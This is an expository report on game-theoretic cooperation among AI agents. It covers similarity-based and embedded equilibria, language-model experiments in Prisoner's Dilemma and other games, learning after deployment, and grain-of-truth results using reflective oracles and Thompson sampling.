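Suppose Alice and Bob send exact copies of one program, with the same instructions, into a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The copies can't communicate, but each knows that the other is a copy and will choose as it does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* credits Brams (1975) and Lewis (1979) with noting that this closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In that problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds a small prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one.

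Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the world. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, it recommends the action that an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. If a copy learns that it will cooperate, it can infer that both copies will get 2. If it learns that it will defect, it can infer that both will get 0, so the theory recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does, so this theory recommends that each defect.

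The case for defecting is clearest if Bob's copy chose yesterday and its choice is in a sealed envelope. Nothing Alice's copy does today can change what is inside. A friend who had looked in the envelope and wanted Alice to do well would advise defecting, whichever choice it contained. Evidential theorists reply that this argument relies on outcomes the copies know will not happen, because a copy gets 3 or −1 only if the two choose differently, which they never do.

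The best argument for cooperating is that copies that follow evidential decision theory get 2 each, while copies that follow causal decision theory get 0. Causal theorists answer that this comparison is unfair because the agents faced different opponents. On their view, the cooperators were lucky in their opponents but chose poorly, since each would have got 3 by defecting. An agent that faced a defector would have got −1 instead of 0 by cooperating.

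Causal theorists also accuse evidential theorists of confusing signs with causes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reproduces a test question about a gene that causes both heart attacks and late rising. Staying in bed would be evidence of a higher heart attack risk, but getting up early would not lower that risk. Evidential theorists can reply that the gene presumably works by making people want to stay in bed, so someone who has already noticed this desire learns nothing more about their genes by getting up. This reply doesn't remove the reason to cooperate with a copy. Copies share the whole decision process, so each keeps learning about the other until it chooses.

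Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

The disagreement matters less to someone who chooses the program. If a developer has to give both players the same program, supplying a cooperator causes both to cooperate, so both theories recommend it. If Alice can change her program without changing Bob's, the two are no longer copies, and her best choice depends on whether his program can detect the difference.

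### Policies that see only their difference

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Alice and Bob each submit a policy that acts after observing one number, which measures how different the two policies are. In the simplest example, a policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

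If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose Alice lowers hers to 1 − *d*, where *d* is at most ½. The gap is now *d*, so her policy cooperates only if its error is at most 1 − 2*d*, and Bob's only if its error is at most 1 − *d*. Her probability of cooperating falls by 2*d* and his by *d*. His falls half as much as hers, which exceeds the third required by the one-third rule, so her payoff drops from 2 to 2 − *d*. Lowering her threshold further reduces her payoff even more, and raising it doesn't help her either, because Bob's policy then cooperates less. The two thresholds are therefore in equilibrium.

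Without the random error, Bob would cooperate at any gap up to 1, so Alice could submit a threshold of 0.4, defect every time and get 3. Even with the error, the players can also settle on any other shared threshold between 0 and 1, at which they cooperate only part of the time, or on thresholds of 0 or less, at which they always defect.

With a suitable measure of difference, showing agents a single number for how different their policies are can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff, just as full access to source code can. But some of these outcomes need a strange measure. For Alice to cooperate every time and Bob only two-thirds of the time, their two different policies have to count as identical under the measure in the paper's proof, and Alice's policy has to count as different from a copy of itself.

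The paper also proves that both players get the same payoff in some equilibria of symmetric games, namely those where no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. This requires each player's payoff to be a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The measure of difference between policies must also treat the players alike and be lowest for copies, and a policy must be able to look very different from its opponent whatever action it takes. If the payoffs in such an equilibrium were unequal, the player with the lower payoff could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. A similarity signal can therefore rule out many of the unequal equilibria that full transparency allows.

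Learning to use such a signal is harder. In the paper's experiments, pairs of neural networks learned to play a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection gives each player −5 and mutual cooperation −1. When randomly initialised networks took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection, because cooperating with similar policies helps a network only if its opponent already does the same. When each network was first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and random policies, 26 of 28 pairs ended up cooperating partially, and the average payoff was about −2.8.

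### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues apply the idea of similarity to the agents' own reasoning. They consider symmetric games in which everyone follows the same policy. Let *b* be Alice's estimate of the probability that Bob would switch to a different policy if she did. The shared policy is a similarity equilibrium if no player who takes this probability into account expects to gain by switching.

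Suppose Alice and Bob both defect, and Alice considers cooperating. With probability *b*, Bob switches too and she gets 2. Otherwise he continues to defect and she gets −1. She expects

2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1,

which is better than 0 if *b* is above 1/3. Now suppose both cooperate and she considers defecting. If Bob switches too, she gets 0, and otherwise she gets 3, so she expects 3(1 − *b*). This is better than 2 only if *b* is below 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below it. This is the one-third rule again, with *b* in place of *p* − *q*.

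When *b* is 0, a similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players must follow whichever shared policy is best for them all. For language-model agents, *b* rarely reaches 1, because the agents would need to have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the players can lose when *b* is less than 1. Let *R* be the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With *n* players who are all equally similar, each gets at least what the best shared policy would give, minus

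*R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹).

To see why, suppose Alice considers switching to the best shared policy. With probability *b*ⁿ⁻¹ all the others switch too, and otherwise her payoff is at most *R* below the best shared payoff. In equilibrium, her current payoff must be at least what she would expect from switching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma *R* is 4, so at *b* = 0.9 each player loses at most 0.4, or 0.8 in total. The actual loss is 0, because 0.9 is well above the threshold.

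Similarity can also help select among equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both pursue a stag, but a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare gives 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. But a hare hunter who considers switching to stag expects 5*b*, so if *b* is above 3/5, both hunting stag is the only similarity equilibrium.

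Some games have no similarity equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. One example is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 1 for a tie. If both players always choose rock, a player who switches to paper gains whenever the other doesn't also switch. If both mix evenly, each expects 1/3, and choosing rock every time is better because the other player may do the same, and they would then tie for 1.

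Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how language models decide. They leave open whether deciding this way is rational. A causal decision theorist who regards similarity as only a correlation would defect at any value of *b*.

### The embedded equilibrium

A single number leaves out much of how two policies may be related. Meulemans and colleagues instead start from a list of possible worlds and their probabilities. Each world specifies every agent's policy and the environment. The list reflects how the agents are related. For example, if a developer has required two agents to share a policy, the list contains only worlds in which they do.

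The agents all know this list, its probabilities and each other's actual policies. To evaluate an action that its own policy sometimes takes, an agent uses the others' actual behaviour. To evaluate an action that its policy never takes, it considers how the others behave in the listed worlds where it would take that action. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if the actual world is on the list and, by these evaluations, no agent could do better.

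In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent assumes that the others' policies would stay the same whatever it did. With copies, the list contains worlds where both cooperate and worlds where both defect, but none where they differ. If both cooperate, each infers that defecting would bring 0, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. Copies are an extreme case. Suppose the list implies only that Bob would defect with probability *r* if Alice did. She would expect 3(1 − *r*) from defecting, so she has no reason to defect if *r* is at least 1/3.

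The approach depends on where the list and its probabilities come from. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that they might come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from a designer. They also define a subjective version, in which each agent relies on its own beliefs, and show that some learning agents come to play it. They argue that agents should expect others to be similar because simpler worlds are more likely. Describing a world with two copies of one agent takes about half as much information as describing a world with two different agents of similar complexity. This supports some initial belief in similarity, but Alice can't use it to determine whether Bob's agent in particular is a copy of hers.

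### How language models respond to a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues asked nine language models to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and maximise their own points. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and took ten samples at each level. Players got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the threshold for a similarity equilibrium is ½.

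When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. The table shows the results as the stated similarity rose.

| Response to rising similarity | Models |
|---|---|
| **Moved from always defecting to always cooperating** | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B |
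| **Never cooperated** | GPT-5.4 mini |
| **Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0%** | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| **Mixed throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose** | GPT-4o |

The six models in the first row reached full cooperation at a stated similarity of 60% to 80%. With only ten samples, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

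The models' written reasoning reproduces the philosophers' dispute. At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that both players would therefore defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same reasoning at 100%, but in one reply at 80% it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. According to a separate model that classified the reasoning, appeals to the agents' symmetry became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of replies. Models seldom mentioned the total payoff, so most of the cooperation seems to come from models pursuing their own points.

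"80% similar" is ambiguous. The calculation behind 1.6 and 1.4 assumes that the other agent makes the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, so cooperating is better only above 75% similarity. More often, the models treated an agent that doesn't match as one that defects regardless of what the first agent does, which gives the threshold of 50%. With the standard payoffs used elsewhere in this report, the thresholds are 2/3 and 1/3 respectively.

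Several tests suggest that some models weigh the similarity score against the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation so that the theoretical threshold fell to 20% and then to 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as the theory predicts. With its reasoning effort set high, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation at about 50% similarity.

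### Other games

Kundu and colleagues tested five of the models on four more games. In a game with three players, each could keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which grew by half and was then shared equally. Contributing costs a player half a unit and gives each of the others half a unit, so the threshold for a similarity equilibrium is again ½. But only Gemini contributed at high rates at 60% similarity and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50% similarity, the chance that both other players do the same as a contributor is only 25%. But a contributor breaks even if only one of them does, and the chance that neither does is also 25%, so their theory doesn't predict the drop in contributions. They did not test games with more than three players.

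The models were already fairly cooperative in the stag hunt. They responded mainly to low similarity scores, by hunting stag less often. In Chicken, Gemma always went straight at 0% similarity, while Gemini still swerved 70% of the time. Some models reasoned that an agent completely different from them would swerve if they went straight. This assumes that 0% similarity guarantees opposite choices.

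### Knowledge of a policy or a response to wording

Rewording the similarity score changed how some models played, which would not happen if they used it only as information about the other agent. Kundu and colleagues restated each score as a difference, so that "70% similar" became "30% different". Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before, but Claude now always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some cases even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

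Other prompts named a test on which the score was supposedly based. The tests ranged from decision-theory problems to a questionnaire about interests such as driving a bus, but the choice of test made little difference. Two of the tests were meaningless: an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched. Gemini and Claude responded to this score as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded it, but at 100% similarity DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

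Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models, using two methods. The first counted how often two models gave the same answers to a test. In the second, a model read another's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two were, without seeing its own answers or knowing what the score was for. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma, seeing only the score. The table gives the average payoff, which would be 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

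| Test | Score from matching answers | Score from the model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-theory problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Personality questions** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Moral choices** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Expert-level exam** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' exam answers differed so much that the matching score led them to defect almost every time. But when they read each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, they judged themselves highly similar and cooperated far more. These judgements varied more with the model judging than with the model being judged, so they are weak evidence about the other agent's policy.

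Even an accurate similarity score may not measure what matters to Alice's agent, which is whether Bob's agent would choose differently in this game if hers did. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every level of similarity, although the scores among the five models were at least 62% on every test except the exam. A model that cooperates with it because of a high score gets 0, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3. The cooperator has then played a best response to a mistaken belief, as a translucent player does when its opponent notices nothing.

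Other experiments separate similarity from identity. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing against either themselves or another AI agent, which changed how much the models contributed in a repeated public goods game. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that such effects come from expecting the other agent to make the same choices. When the other agent's choices would match theirs, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. This fits evidential reasoning better than loyalty to one's own kind, though here too the models relied on what the prompt told them.

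Agents' actual similarity may affect how they play even when no one tells them about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 276 pairs of models in eight games, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more. This correlation doesn't show that the models recognised the similarity, since two models that are both inclined to cooperate will cooperate whether or not they recognise it.

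In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave agents a better basis for judging similarity. The agents had to infer how alike they were from records of past play, either against each other or separately against the same background characters. Agents that planned ahead settled consistently into stable cooperation. The separate-play case is more informative because the two agents have had no chance to reward or punish each other. A record of separate play is also harder to misread than a bare percentage, since it shows an agent what the other did in situations they both faced.

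## Agents that go on learning after deployment

The third premise of the argument from inspection to equilibrium is that the policy an agent inspects is the policy it then plays against. Bob can break this premise by secretly swapping one agent for another. It can also fail without deception, because many agents keep learning while in use. If Alice's agent inspects Bob's on Monday and plays against it on Friday, Bob's agent may behave differently because of what it learned in between.

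### Context, memory and weights

Suppose Bob's agent cooperates if at least 80% of the moves in its records of other players were cooperative, and otherwise defects. Alice can read and understand this whole rule. Whether she can predict the agent's next move depends on where the records come from.

A language model learns in context when it adapts to the text of the current session, such as its opponent's earlier moves. Its weights stay the same, so Bob's agent still follows the rule that Alice inspected. If the agent's context contains only the record of its games against hers, she has seen all of it and can work out what the agent will do. But the context may also contain things she cannot see, such as private instructions or the results of a web search.

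An agent with stored memory keeps records from earlier sessions, including sessions with other people. If its memory holds ten moves by other players, three of them defections, it will defect against Alice whatever she does. To predict this, she would need to know what the memory contains when they play.

Changing the weights can alter the rule itself. Another round of training might raise the threshold from 80% to 95%, or replace the rule with a different one. To predict the change, Alice would need to know the training method and the data the agent will train on before the game, and some of that data may not exist yet.

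| | What stays the same | What an inspector needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning in context** | The weights | The rule and the full context, including its private parts |
| **Stored memory** | The weights | The rule, the current context and memory, and what the agent will add to its memory before the game |
| **Changing weights** | At most the training method | The current weights, the training method and the future training data |

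Commercial language models adapt mostly through context and memory. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can carry notes from one conversation to another, while developers usually change the weights by releasing a new version. Other systems, such as the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, adapt continuously.

If the method of learning counts as part of the policy, the premise that an agent plays the policy that was inspected still holds for agents that learn through context or memory. Kang (2026) points out in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that an agent with fixed starting beliefs, a fixed way of updating them and a fixed way of choosing actions follows one unchanging rule from histories to actions, however much its behaviour varies. But the second premise, that the policy fixes what the agent will do, then holds only for an inspector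 who also knows the history. This approach also doesn't help if a developer decides along the way how to retrain the agent, because no fixed rule describes those decisions.

An out-of-date inspection can still support cooperation. Suppose Alice has established that Bob's agent cooperates exactly when hers does, but with probability *u* an update has since made it always defect. By cooperating, she raises the probability that Bob's agent cooperates by 1 − *u*, so under the one-third rule she should cooperate if *u* is at most 2/3. If *u* is 20%, her expected payoff from cooperating is 1.4, compared with 2 if she were sure that nothing had changed.

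### Learning to predict an opponent by playing

Agents that keep learning might not need to inspect each other, because they could learn each other's policies by playing repeatedly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem to this effect in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player assigns prior probabilities to the policies the others might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or that the others are rational.

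The theorem requires each prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the other players are actually using. Even a small grain is enough for accurate prediction. Suppose Bob's policy doesn't randomise and Alice gives it a prior probability of 1%. Then her prior gives his whole sequence of moves a probability of at least 1%, however long the game lasts. Each time he makes a move to which she gave a probability of ½ or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most six times, because a seventh would take it below 1%. Meulemans and colleagues state a general form of this bound, in which the expected total prediction error, measured in a suitable way, is at most the negative logarithm of the prior probability of the truth.

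Once both players predict each other well and respond optimally to their predictions, their play is close to that of a Nash equilibrium. They may still be wrong about situations that never arise. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other follows grim trigger, so both cooperate in every round. Bob would actually keep cooperating even if Alice defected, but she never finds this out because she never defects. Kalai and Lehrer show that even when players hold such mistaken beliefs, some Nash equilibrium would produce almost the same moves. In this example, it is the one in which both players follow grim trigger.

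Alice keeps cooperating because she mistakenly believes that Bob would retaliate if she defected, and playing against him doesn't correct this belief. If she could read his policy, she would see that he never retaliates, and she would defect in every round for a payoff of 3.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* retells an example of Kalai and Lehrer's in which every player follows some version of grim trigger, and the versions differ in when they stop cooperating unprovoked. A simpler case has only two possible policies, grim trigger and always defecting. Suppose Alice thinks Bob follows grim trigger with probability *m*. If she follows it too, she gets 2/(1 − γ) against grim trigger and −1 against a defector. If she always defects, she gets 3 or 0. She should therefore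 follow grim trigger when

*m* ≥ (1 − γ)/(2γ).

With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 5.6%. If both players start with a prior of 10% on *m*, they cooperate forever, and if both start with 5%, they defect forever. Both pairs of priors contain a grain of truth, and both outcomes are equilibria.

### Why priors tend to leave out the truth

Priors that contain a grain of truth are hard to find outside such small examples. Meulemans and colleagues explain why one can't simply add the missing policies. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of policies the other might follow. Alice's best policy depends on her list and may be missing from Bob's. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best policy may change to one that isn't on Alice's list. If she adds that one, her best policy may change again.

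John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) proves that for many games no reasonably rich list of policies can work. Take repeated matching pennies, where Alice wants the coins to match, and suppose her policy is optimal given her beliefs and never randomises. Bob could then follow a policy that computes her next move from the history and shows the other face, so that she loses every round. If her prior gave this policy any positive probability, she would learn to predict its moves and win almost every round. That contradicts her losing every round, so her prior must rule the policy out, even though it is hardly more complicated than hers. A list therefore fails if it contains her optimal policy and, for every policy on it, the simple variation that defeats it.

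Dean Foster and Peyton Young reach a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), starting from uncertainty about payoffs. They change each payoff in a game like matching pennies by a small random amount that only the player receiving that payoff knows. A rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between two moves. After the random changes, exact indifference has probability zero, so the players choose definite moves. If both had learned to predict well, each would be nearly certain of the other's next move and would play a best response to it. But in matching pennies, no pair of definite moves are best responses to each other, so at least one player never learns to predict the other.

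In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell consider players who adjust the probabilities of their actions over time without forming beliefs. They call an adjustment rule "uncoupled" if it can depend on a player's own payoffs and on everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

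A three-player game illustrates their argument. Alice wants her coin to match Bob's, Bob wants his to match Carol's, and Carol wants hers to differ from Alice's. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

1. Alice randomises only if Bob's odds leave her indifferent, so her payoffs determine his equilibrium odds. In the same way, Bob's payoffs determine Carol's odds, and Carol's payoffs determine Alice's.
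2. If Bob's and Carol's payoffs changed slightly, the equilibrium odds of Carol and Alice would change, while Bob's would stay even. Alice's rule cannot depend on those payoffs, but it has to stop adjusting at every one of these equilibria. It must therefore stop whenever Bob's odds are even, whatever her own odds and Carol's are.
3. Near the equilibrium, Alice therefore reacts only to Bob's distance from even odds. Bob likewise reacts only to Carol's distance, and Carol only to Alice's.
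4. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the three players' distances from even odds. They change at the rates *k*₁*b*, *k*₂*c* and *k*₃*a*, for some constants *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃. The solutions are combinations of terms that grow or shrink like *e*^(λ*t*), where λ³ = *k*₁*k*₂*k*₃. Unless this product is zero, its three cube roots are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part. Almost any small disturbance therefore grows.

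No player's rule corrects that player's distance from equilibrium, because the rule lacks the information needed to determine the player's equilibrium odds. The theorem doesn't cover rules with longer memory or random experimentation, and later researchers found uncoupled rules of this kind that stay close to equilibrium most of the time.

### Which of these obstacles inspection removes

Inspection can remove Hart and Mas-Colell's obstacle if it reveals the other players' payoffs. Alice's agent could then calculate the equilibrium of the three-player game and move its odds steadily towards ½, and if the others did the same, any disturbance would shrink. But a policy's code may not reveal its owner's payoffs. A program that always defects could belong to an owner who gains 1 by defecting or to one who gains 100.

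Foster and Young's theorem concerns players who see only each other's actions. If they could also read each other's payoffs, they could calculate the exact equilibrium odds, but each would then be indifferent and have no reason to choose those odds over any others.

In Nachbar's case, Alice doesn't need a prior that includes Bob's policy if she can read it. But inspection also makes it easy to write a policy that defeats hers, since Bob's agent can run a copy of her policy and do the opposite. If both agents read each other before choosing, each policy depends on the other, which is circular. Inspection lets the players learn each other's policies and payoffs, but in games like matching pennies they still need a consistent way to randomise.

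### How reflective oracles supply a grain of truth

It took 22 years for anyone to find a rich class of policies that solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The solution uses reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that can consult them too. A question names a machine, an input and a number *p*, and asks whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. (For a machine that might run forever, the oracle treats the missing probability as if it belonged to one of the possible outputs.)

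An agent can use these answers to estimate any machine's probabilities as accurately as it needs, because each well-chosen question halves the range of possible values. It never has to run the other machine, so two agents can predict each other without an endless chain of simulations.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a machine might ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes would make the machine output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so both would be wrong. The oracle therefore has to answer yes or no with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

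*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers all the policies that machines with such an oracle can carry out. This class includes every ordinary computable policy and the optimal policies for agents whose prior covers the whole class. Because an agent's best policy is already in the class, adding it no longer starts an endless cycle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* completes the earlier work's proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting. If all the players in a known repeated game have priors of this kind and share one oracle, they come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

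These agents avoid Nachbar's conflict because of how they break ties. When two moves look equally good, an agent queries the oracle about which is better, and the oracle may answer at random. A machine designed to defeat this agent can calculate the odds of each move but can't predict which one the agent will make. Optimal policies that never randomise also exist, but they need not belong to the class.

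No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly. If a program could calculate the probability that the oracle says yes, even roughly, we could write another program that does this for the question "will this program output 1 with probability greater than ½?" and outputs 0 if yes is the more likely answer, and 1 otherwise. Unlike the earlier machine, this program doesn't draw an answer from the oracle, so its output is certain. If it outputs 1, the oracle must always say yes, so the program should have output 0. If it outputs 0, the oracle must always say no, so the program should have output 1.

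Some reflective oracles, however, are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right probabilities, but nobody can tell how close any guess is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls the result "purely theoretical", but suggests that such approximations could lead to practical methods.

An agent that doesn't know which game it is playing may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never test this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents don't know the rewards, any combination of deterministic policies can be optimal given suitable beliefs, and nothing the agents observe will contradict those beliefs. Agents' accurate predictions of what does happen are therefore very weak evidence that they are behaving well.

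*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* gets around this with Thompson sampling. An agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The agent therefore sometimes acts on optimistic hypotheses and finds out whether they are right. In any computable game, the probability that such an agent's policy is close to a best response approaches 1.

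Agents that learn to play an equilibrium may still not cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two agents using Thompson sampling may end up defecting in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

### Agents that also predict themselves

Kalai and Lehrer's players form beliefs only about the other players. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions, and can therefore treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a repeated game where everyone sees every move, these agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs about how the agents are related. If they all have the same beliefs, they approach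 an embedded equilibrium. The proof requires that the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and that no agent rules out any of its own actions in advance.

One of the paper's examples shows how such agents can learn that they are copies. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, caring only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from some distribution. Let *m* be the probability that an independently drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the odds that the other agent is a copy are

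α : (1 − α)*m*,

because a copy would certainly have matched the agent's own moves. With the paper's payoffs, the agents start cooperating once these odds are better than even.

If α is 10%, for example, *m* has to fall below 1/9. If each round of defection rules out half the remaining independent policies, the agents defect for four rounds and then cooperate forever. But if a fifth of all policies would always defect, *m* never falls below 1/5, and the agents never cooperate. Ordinary Bayesian agents who cared only about the current round would defect in every round if they knew that their choices couldn't affect the other agent's current move.

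The guarantee for self-predicting agents is in one way weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's. They show that in a repeated game with visible moves, the play of agents with well-tested but different beliefs always matches some Nash equilibrium. But Meulemans and colleagues show that some subjective embedded equilibria match no embedded equilibrium. Two agents can therefore keep cooperating because of beliefs about their similarity that their play never contradicts, even though those beliefs fit no single account of how the agents are related.

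The agents also need a grain of truth about worlds that include the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues provide this with an oracle that answers questions about the agents' own method of prediction. The agents' prior then covers every computable world, but they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow unlimited planning, but they assign the missing probabilities arbitrarily when a machine never halts.

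### "Reasonably reasoning" agents

Kang tries to bring these guarantees closer to existing language models. Such models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so Kang treats them as samplers. A sampler picks one hypothesis about its opponent's policy at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plays a best response to that hypothesis. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from sampling is at most the probability that two independent picks would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives the other 10% to a second loses at most 0.18, and one that is 99% sure loses at most about 0.02.

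Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually play close to a best response to those beliefs. For samplers, the theorem has four main conditions:

- **A list that contains the truth.** Each agent considers a finite list of policies, and the list includes the one its opponent is really following.
- **Informative play.** What happens in the game eventually rules out every listed policy that would call for a different response.
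- **Follow-through.** Each agent carries out the plan it has selected.
- **A suitable game.** The theorem excludes games in which every player would get less than their minimax payoff if they had to reveal a definite action in advance. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both excluded.

Under these conditions, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays close, though the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. The guarantee covers only the path that play actually takes. Kang borrows this restriction from Norman (2022), who showed that agents can avoid Nachbar's conflict in many games if they have to predict and respond well only in situations that arise.

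Kang also considers agents that look only one move ahead. If they learn to predict each other's next move, they come to play an equilibrium of the one-shot game, but they can't be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

### Five simulated games

Kang tested this with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. The five games were:

- **Battle of the Sexes.** Two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones.
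- **The Prisoner's Dilemma.**
- **Promo.** Two firms can take turns running promotions, and can punish each other with a price war.
- **Samaritan.** A helper decides whether to support a recipient, who can work or shirk.
- **Lemons.** A seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The weights stayed fixed, so all learning took place in context.

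The model chose its moves in one of three ways. It answered directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move and then responded, or used the sampling method. In the sampling method, the model picks a description of its opponent from a list, and the procedure simulates various responses to find the best one.

Kang ran each combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The first score counts any move pair that belongs to a one-shot equilibrium or to a chosen cooperative pattern. The second counts only the cooperative pattern, which Kang described in the prompt, telling the agents to expect it from each other. In a final test, the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations. Each cell below gives the percentages for direct answers, one-step prediction and sampling, in that order.

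| | Any equilibrium | Cooperative pattern | Cooperative pattern, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the Sexes** | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 15 / 72.7 |
| **Promo** | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
| **Samaritan** | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 5 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
| **Lemons** | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 10 / 5 / 75 |

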